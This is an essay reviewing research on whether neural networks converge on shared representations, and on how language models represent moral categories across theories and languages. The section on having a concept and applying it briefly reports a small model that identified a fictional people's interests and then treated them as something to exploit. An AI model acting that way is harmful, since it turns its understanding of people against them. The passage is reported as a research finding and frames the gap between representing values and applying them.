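Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Two networks represent the world similarly if inputs that are close together in one network's space are also close together in the other's.

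Huh and his colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and the researchers think this tendency grows with size. When they compared 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match.

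Huh and colleagues' clearest example of convergence is color. Models trained only on text arrange color words roughly as people perceive the colors, and so does a model based on which colors occur together in photographs. Moral concepts are less likely to work this way. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot converge if they receive different information, and give the example of trying to convey a belief in freedom of speech with an image. Similarly, a photograph of a man hitting an older man does not show that he is hitting his father.

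Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger networks can score as more similar even if they have nothing in common, partly because researchers compare more pairs of layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their images, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. On one measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On a measure of how well each item's nearest neighbors match across networks, it stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they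 are.

Agreement about neighbors would still be informative about morality. For example, one could ask whether hitting one's father lies closer to hitting a stranger or to insulting one's father. But these results come from images and captions, and they may not carry over to moral judgments.

### Why languages meet in the middle

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and it represents a sentence and its translation most similarly in the middle ones. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains this with pairs of artificial languages. The two languages in a pair share the abstract rules that determine what a sentence is about, but each has its own rules for turning that content into words. To predict the next word, an ideal system first infers the shared content from the words so far, then works out how to continue in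 the right language. Small networks trained on these languages showed the same pattern, even when the researchers trained a separate network on each language.

There is some evidence of this in natural languages. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, took three models, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French, and gave each *The Little Prince* in its own language. They used half the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models, then tested it on the other half. Compared with untrained models, the correlation rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers. The similarity was modest and generally greatest between English and French.

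Doshi and colleagues assume that the abstract content is the same in every language. That is reasonable for sentences about apples, but whether *bu daode* and "immoral" have the same content is in dispute. Their theory suggests a test, because languages that share less structure should match less well. If sentences about wrongdoing matched less well across languages than sentences about apples, people might be dividing up wrongdoing differently. But a poor match could also mean that the model had seen too little text in one of the languages, which reduces similarity in their theory too.

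### Three acts and three societies

Suppose that a learner has to predict how seriously people in several invented societies take three acts, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Society | Hitting a weak stranger | Insulting one's father | Hitting one's father |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Two shared features, harm and disrespect, explain all nine ratings from societies A, B and C, with weights that differ by society. The three acts score 1, 0 and 1 for harm and 0, 1 and 1 for disrespect. Society A gives harm a weight of 3 and disrespect a weight of 1, so its ratings are 3, 1 and 3 + 1 = 4. Society B reverses the weights, and society C gives each feature a weight of 2. The smallest number of features that can explain a table in this way is its *rank*, which is 2 here.

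Society D agrees with C except that it treats hitting one's father as a separate kind of wrong. Weights of 2 and 2 predict a rating of 4, but D's rating is 9. The learner needs a third feature that only hitting one's father has, so adding D raises the rank to 3.

However, the rank does not determine which features the ratings are divided into. Each row of the next table gives a pair of features that exactly reproduces the ratings of A, B and C.

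| Features | Scores on the three acts | Weights in A | Weights in B | Weights in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm; disrespect | (1, 0, 1); (0, 1, 1) | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Harm plus disrespect; harm minus disrespect | (1, 1, 2); (1, −1, 0) | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| What A condemns; what B condemns | (3, 1, 4); (1, 3, 4) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

If the features are harm and disrespect, the three societies care about different things. If the features are the sum and difference of those two, the societies care equally about wrongdoing in general but differ in how far they lean toward protecting the weak or protecting rank. The second pair contains no moral categories, only a record of who condemns what. Infinitely many other pairs fit the ratings equally well. Factor analysis of questionnaires has the same problem.

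To choose between them, a learner needs some further preference. One candidate is sparsity, a preference for as many zeros as possible, but the result depends on whether the learner applies it to the features' scores or to the weights. Any feature that fits A, B and C must score hitting one's father as the sum of its scores on the other two acts. Apart from scale, only three such features contain a zero: harm, disrespect, and harm minus disrespect. If the learner also rules out negative numbers, only harm and disrespect remain. But a learner that prefers zeros in the weights, so that each society uses as few features as possible, will choose "what A condemns" and "what B condemns".

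*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that used 4.7 million judgments, made by people and two AI models, about which of several objects was the odd one out. The method required features to be sparse and positive, and it produced 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related". The readable categories came partly from the data and partly from those two requirements, which the researchers chose.

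Convergence between learners also would not settle whether morality is divided up the same way everywhere. If one network represents acts by their harm and disrespect, and another by the sum and difference of the two, every distance between two acts is about 1.4 times as long in the second. Each act therefore has the same nearest neighbors in both networks, and they would agree perfectly on the measure Gröger and colleagues trust most. Wentworth and Lorell count two variables as equivalent if each can be worked out from the other, as these two pairs can. Their theorem could guarantee that the networks can translate each other's moral concepts, but not that they divide up morality in the same way.

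The rating of 9 in society D is also ambiguous. People in D may have a category like *buxiao*, or they may think that harm and disrespect are much worse together than apart. These ratings can't distinguish the two explanations, because multiplying the harm scores by the disrespect scores gives (0, 0, 1), which is the same as the missing feature. One could test this by asking people in D about a student who hits a teacher. If they rate it about 9, the combination matters. If they rate it about 4, there is something special about fathers.

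### What each view predicts

The rival views of morality imply different things about what a learner trained on many societies should find.

| View | What the learner should extract | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is the common core | One main feature, perceived harm, with beliefs about who can be harmed | Condemnation that remains after accounting for perceived harm |
| Three ethics | Three kinds of reason, found in every language but not equally often | A common kind of reason that fits none of the three |
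| Moral foundations | Five or six features that each society attaches to different acts | Features that merge in one language and split in another |
| Cooperation | Seven features, with local values as combinations of them | A local value that no combination predicts |
| "Morality" is a local category | General ideas of good and bad, but groupings that differ by society | The same line between moral and other rules in models trained on separate languages |

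If harm were a single feature with the same scores everywhere, each society's ratings would be a multiple of every other's. The ratings of A and B rule this out. Schein and Gray would answer that people in B think an insult does a father more damage than people in A think it does. If so, the learner should have a separate record of B's beliefs about fathers, and changing those beliefs inside the learner should change its predictions of what people in B condemn. That would be a stricter test than asking whether the learner has a concept of harm, since almost any learner would have one.

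Shweder's three ethics classify the reasons behind moral verdicts, so a learning system would need text in which people explain their verdicts, not just a table of the verdicts, to extract them.

Moral foundations theory holds that the foundations are innate in humans, and it traces purity to the need to avoid disease. A language model did not evolve under that pressure, so it would have to learn any concept of purity from human writing. As with the questionnaires, then, testing a language model for the six foundations would not show whether people are born with them, whatever the result.

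The cooperation theory is most closely connected to natural abstractions, because it derives moral rules from problems that any group of agents might face. At its boldest, it would predict that artificial agents that had never read human text, but had to share resources and trade favors, would develop moral categories similar to those of humans. One reader of the online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expects ideas like "good" to be shared across human cultures but perhaps not by intelligent creatures that live like ants.

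If Machery is right that morality is a historical invention, a learner could still accurately predict what English speakers call immoral, but it would have no reason to apply that category to Chinese text. A model trained on a mixture of languages might do so anyway if most of its text was English, so models trained on one language each would be a fairer test.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility, which none of these views allows for, that two systems might converge on a distinction people have no adequate concept for. A moral feature common to many models might then match none of the categories people have proposed.

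### Whose text the learner reads

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that learners may agree because they have similar designs, goals and data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the world itself divides up the way they divide it. Ramidi and Scharp object to the Platonic hypothesis on the related ground that all the available data come from humans living on Earth. That matters less here because the question is about humans. The more serious problem is that some societies have written far more of the available text than others.

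Suppose 90% of the text comes from society A and 10% from B, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If it minimizes squared error, its best single guesses for the three acts are 2.8, 1.2 and 4.0. These are close to A's view but far too low for B on insulting one's father. The range of societies covered matters as well as the amount of text. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), convergence depends on the training tasks together covering the whole underlying structure. If we treat each society as a task, a learner that read only A would need just one feature and could not separate harm from disrespect. A learner that never read D would not need to form the third feature, however much it read from the other societies.

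Real text usually contains clues to its origin, such as its language, names and subject matter. A good predictor should therefore learn to tell societies apart, and the easiest way may be to store what each one condemns. Doshi and colleagues found a similar separation in a network trained on their artificial languages. Without sentences that mixed the two, the network gave both languages the same internal geometry but stored them along different directions. A simple classifier that could read the shared content in one language failed on the other. More data did not help much, but the classifier worked once there were enough mixed sentences. A language model could likewise have similar categories of harm in English and Korean without having a single category that covers both.

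Powerful institutions can also make a local category useful everywhere. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that a category becomes important for prediction if influential enough people use it. Research ethics committees have brought signed consent forms to places where people prefer to agree aloud, so a learner needs the committees' concept of consent to predict what people there write about medical research. Finding that concept in text from many countries would not show that people in each country arrived at it independently.

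### Having a concept and applying it

An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts Brahmins will condemn without condemning those acts herself. Similarly, a system trained to predict text may represent filial duty accurately, and use it to predict what a Korean judge will write, without using it as a standard when giving advice. *Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models* describes a small model that correctly identified the interests of a fictional people and then treated them as something to exploit.

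There is some evidence of this gap outside morality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave reasoning problems to language models and trained a simple classifier to read from one model's internal state whether its answer was right. On other models, the classifier was correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. But removing this information from the models changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, so they seem to have made little use of information they had. The effect may be small partly because there was little information to remove, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 63% of the time.

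In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of Good, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argues that the most advanced models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is more cautious and compares moral concepts to image recognition. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but someone trying to fool one can change a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, and the classifier will label the apple a toaster. A system's idea of goodness might similarly match ours in ordinary cases but differ from it when the system pursues goodness single-mindedly.

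Even with a perfect set of categories, a learning system would still need to choose how to weight them. If it had extracted harm and disrespect from the ratings of A, B and C, it could not rank hitting a weak stranger against insulting one's father without weights, and A's and B's weights give opposite answers.

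## What language models have been found to represent

Most research on the morality of language models has relied on their written answers to questionnaires or dilemmas. But a model could answer sensibly by imitating people's answers, without having any stable moral categories. Two studies from 2026 therefore looked for moral categories in the models' internal states.

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, to decide whether a text belongs to some category. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and texts in the category lie further along it than other texts.

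A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a language model's internal states as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it without category labels, then interpret each entry, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Directions for five foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used two versions of each, one trained only to predict text and one trained further as an assistant, for a total of 14 models.

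The researchers started from one-sentence stories that psychologists published in 2015 to illustrate the moral foundations. In one of the care stories, a woman comments out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. An AI model wrote more in the same style, giving about 200 each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. As a control, they added roughly 200 stories in which someone breaks a social convention, a category they took from Turiel. The care direction at a given layer is the average internal state for the care stories minus the average for the control stories.

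The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven raw models, posts with a given label tended to lie further along the matching direction than posts with no moral content, but the separation was modest. In the median raw model, the authority direction ranked a random authority post above a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the raw version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, the labeled posts tended to rank below the non-moral posts in a third of the layers.

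To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, Yu and colleagues added them to its internal state while it answered the newer moral foundations questionnaire. Adding the care direction raised the model's agreement with the care statements, and subtracting it lowered that agreement. The change in agreement was roughly proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The largest amount was a fifth of the normal size of the internal state, which would move answers by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale in the assistant version of the same Llama. Changing the internal state by this much reduced the models' general ability only slightly, lowering scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points.

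In four models, the researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features closest to each direction. Some were narrower than a foundation. In Llama, for example, one care feature responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, pushing on the ten features together moved the answers more than pushing on the whole direction.

### How the foundations are arranged

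In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty, at each layer of three smaller models from the research institute Ai2. For each foundation, an AI model used handwritten examples to write 40 moral sentences and a matching neutral sentence for each. The probes classified new sentences almost perfectly, but each was tested on only 16, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

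The angles between the six directions are more informative. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. If a model represented only that a text was morally loaded, all six directions would nearly coincide. Their average similarity was about 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. Six directions for non-moral properties, such as tense and grammaticality, had an average similarity of only 0.01. The common element might be perceived harm, a general idea of wrongdoing or just emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson did not run a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

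The two studies differ on which foundations lie close together. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and purity were the most consistent pair, sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Schein and Gray would expect this, since both involve protecting something vulnerable. Yu and colleagues, however, found purity far from the other foundations in 12 of their 14 models. Care also stood somewhat apart, while fairness, loyalty and authority were close together. One study measured closeness by the angles between probes and the other by how well a direction separated two groups of Reddit posts, so the arrangement may depend on the method as much as on the models.

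Neither study found the division between individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could hardly have confirmed it, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in ten. Still, its absence is surprising, since Americans' questionnaire answers show the division clearly and these models learned mostly from English text. The division may be missing because questionnaires show which concerns tend to occur in the same people, while a model's directions reflect which wrongs are written about in similar ways. Conservatives may care about both treason and chastity, but texts about the two have little in common.

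### What a successful probe shows

Both studies used labels from moral foundations theory, so their results are partly circular. A probe trained on one theory's labels will find that theory's categories whenever the model's internal state contains enough information to tell them apart, so its success does not show that the model itself divides morality that way.

Suppose that a model represents three acts only by how harmful and how disrespectful they are, as in the invented ratings used earlier. Hitting a weak stranger is (1, 0), insulting one's father is (0, 1) and hitting one's father is (1, 1). A probe can reproduce all eight ways of dividing these acts into those that belong to a category and those that don't. For example, it can pick out only hitting one's father by checking whether the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. A psychologist who believes in a separate category of violence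 against parents would therefore find it in this model, although the model stores only harm and disrespect.

This problem is worse in real models. The smaller ones in Reblitz-Richardson's study have 2,048 numbers in each internal state, and each probe learned from only 64 sentences, so it could have fitted any labeling of those sentences, including a random one. Success on new sentences shows that the information is present. But the probes for tense and grammaticality succeeded just as completely, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model's idea of the world is organized by the distinction the probe detects.

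The choice of texts also made the foundations easier to separate. When Yu and colleagues asked an AI model for stories about emotional harm, they told it to avoid family, close friends and people in authority. This excluded cases the theories disagree about, such as a son insulting his father. They also kept only the Reddit posts that had a single label.

Sparse autoencoders are less open to this objection because they learn without moral labels. But Yu and colleagues selected the features closest to the foundation directions, then had another AI model assign each one to one of the five foundations or to none. People checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them. In one model, a feature that responds to descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food was still assigned to care.

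In one test, Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the internal states for the moral sentences by similarity alone, without using the labels. The groups hardly matched the foundations, with a best score of 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This result does not favor any rival theory, because the groups may follow topic or phrasing, and the categories of other theories might match them just as badly.

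The directions also depended on who wrote the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson worked out each foundation's direction a second time, from the psychologists' 2015 stories. The two directions for the same foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 for authority and at most 0.21 for any foundation. That is lower than the average similarity between directions for *different* foundations, which was about 0.41 when they were computed the same way from the AI-written sentences alone. Some of this is noise, since there were only five of the 2015 stories per foundation, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that a model has a single direction for authority.

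### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with several thousand sentences about conduct, written by people from many societies. Researchers would label every sentence under each rival scheme, including perceived harm, the three ethics, the foundations and the seven cooperative values. Chinese speakers would mark the acts that are *bu wenming* (uncivilized), and Persian speakers would mark those that show *qeirat* or a lack of it. The sentences should include acts that the schemes classify differently, such as spitting in the street or failing to visit one's parents.

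AI models could do some of the labeling. *MoVa* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to mark whether a text involves each of the seven cooperative values. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) tags statements under several theories at once. One example is the statement that people should honor contracts but may renegotiate them when circumstances change dramatically. It is tagged as fairness among the moral foundations and as reciprocity in a column that seems to stand for morality as cooperation. That column also has tags such as "environment" and "self_care", which are not among the seven values, so people would have to check the labels.

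The researchers could then compare how simply the model represents each scheme. They could measure how many labeled examples a probe needs before it classifies new sentences correctly, or how many sparse autoencoder features it takes to pick out a category. If one feature were enough for *qeirat* but authority took thirty, the model would represent the Persian category more directly than the psychologists' category. The researchers could also train probes on random groupings of the same size to see how well a probe does with meaningless categories.

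Finally, the researchers would compare causal effects. Suppose a model correctly predicts people's verdicts on 90% of new acts, and the researchers remove the directions for one scheme at a time from its internal state. The figures in the table are invented.

| Directions removed | Number | Correct predictions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7 | 89% |
| Perceived harm | 1 | 75% |
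| Three ethics | 3 | 65% |
| Six foundations | 6 | 64% |
| Seven cooperative values | 7 | 63% |

The three ethics would be the best account of how the model predicts verdicts if removing them did much more damage than removing harm alone and the longer lists added almost nothing. The comparison with random directions matters because deleting anything from a model may disturb it. Reblitz-Richardson also removed foundation directions in a preliminary check, but did not compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

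The same method could test whether *qeirat* is a compound of loyalty, authority and purity. If a probe could still recognize *qeirat* after those three directions were removed, the model would seem to represent something beyond those three foundations. But a large remainder could also come from the style of the Persian examples. Reblitz-Richardson tried something similar with dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The two relevant foundations accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Much of the rest probably arose because the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were not.

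### The same dilemma in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared how 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered moral questions in six languages. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters. One set of dilemmas came with the majority judgments of native speakers of each language. The table shows how well the models matched those judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and which ethical theory was most prominent when one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, explained its answers.

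| Language | Match with native speakers | Leading theory in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | Utilitarianism |
| Spanish | 0.63 | Utilitarianism |
| Chinese | 0.62 | Utilitarianism |
| Russian | 0.57 | Utilitarianism |
| Arabic | 0.47 | Utilitarianism |
| Hindi | 0.32 | Deontology |

Farid and colleagues conclude that the language used changes a model's judgments but mostly not the moral abstractions it applies. They also tested whether the values native speakers reported on the newer moral foundations questionnaire predicted the models' choices. The care foundation did not reliably predict the choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the foundations did.

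The finding about judgments may reflect the models' language ability rather than morality. A model that is weak in Hindi will match Hindi speakers' judgments poorly, and the explanations in Hindi were also shorter. On a Chinese set of questions, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese, which is hard to explain by any moral outlook.

The finding about abstractions has the same circularity problem. Another AI model classified the explanations using a list of ten ethical theories, and an expert checked 40 of them. Such a classifier will label an explanation utilitarian whenever it mentions consequences, as most explanations of a dilemma do. The explanations also may not reflect what determined the model's choice. Still, some of the results are hard to dismiss. At most 3% of explanations in any language, including Arabic and Hindi, were based on God's commands, whereas reasons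 of divinity were far more common among the Indian children in Vadodara.

Answers to everyday questions seem to change more with language. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five multilingual models 20 questions in six languages, on topics such as health, business and education. The questions contained no cultural clues. Even after the researchers translated all the answers into English, another AI model could usually tell which culture went with the original language. So a model may draw on Indian circumstances when it gives advice in Hindi but still justify a moral choice much as it would in English. Neither study alone shows this, because Jain and Chopra did not ask about morals and the two studies used different models.

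### What models know about other countries

A model could also apply one morality in its own answers while knowing that other people have different ones. Two studies from 2025 tested this knowledge against two surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable 19 things are, from divorce to bribery, and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey covered eight moral issues in 39 countries.

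Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared how likely language models were to continue a sentence about an act in a given country with "always justifiable" or with "never justifiable". The models' scores varied less between countries than people's survey answers did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. Two of the models treated homosexuality as one of the topics countries agree on most, although it is one of the most divisive.

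The comparison is rough because a difference in the likelihood of two phrases is not a rating. The researchers also counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries where many people declined to answer look stricter than they are. More importantly, the five models had only 125 to 774 million parameters, very small by current standards.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, included larger models and measured how closely their scores tracked the surveys. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew, while several other models, including some with 70 billion parameters, were near zero or negative. These correlations don't show that GPT-4o represents how countries differ, because they cover all countries and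 topics together. A model that gave every country the same ratings, with theft worse than divorce, would also get a positive score. The researchers asked GPT-4o directly for ratings but scored the open models by how likely they found certain phrases, so some of the gap may come from the method.

### Which predictions the results favor

The two studies of internal states cover models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the two multilingual studies cover models of similar or smaller size. The strongest current systems are larger and mostly untested in this way, partly because their developers do not release the parameters outside researchers would need, so extrapolating to them is risky. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how leading models of that year and a representative sample of Americans responded to 116 moral stories. Most of the models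 gave more weight to care and fairness than the Americans did, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. Each developer's larger models differed more from the Americans than its smaller ones did.

Within these limits, the results count against the simplest version of the view that harm is the common core of morality, on which a learner would have one main moral feature. Yu and colleagues go too far in thinking that their separate directions support pluralism over harm-based accounts, because Schein and Gray also expect people to distinguish kinds of harm, and any competent reader can tell a story about treason from one about an insult. The six directions also had something in common, which could be the perceived harm that Schein and Gray's theory requires.

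Studies of language models give some support to moral foundations theory. Its categories can be read from the internal states of models from several developers, and altering these representations changes the models' answers in the expected direction. The similarity between the developers' models also fits the idea that different learners converge, though these models learned from overlapping text. But loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, which does not fit a list of five equally distinct foundations. Neither study of internal states could show whether foundations merge in one language and separate in another, because both used English.

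Neither study tested the labels of Shweder's three ethics or of the cooperation theory. The explanations that Farid and colleagues collected are indirect evidence about the three ethics. The Hindi explanations gave more weight to duty, as Shweder might expect, but reasons of divinity, which should appear in every language, were almost absent. This may reflect how developers train assistants more than the texts the models learned from.

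If morality is a local category, models trained on separate languages should distinguish moral rules from other rules differently. Yu and colleagues' control stories offer a way to test this, since their directions are meant to separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. In English, they found only a weak distinction. A model trained only on Chinese text might group spitting with murder or separate the two, and either result would be informative. These studies cannot settle the question because their models were trained on mixtures of languages, usually dominated by English.
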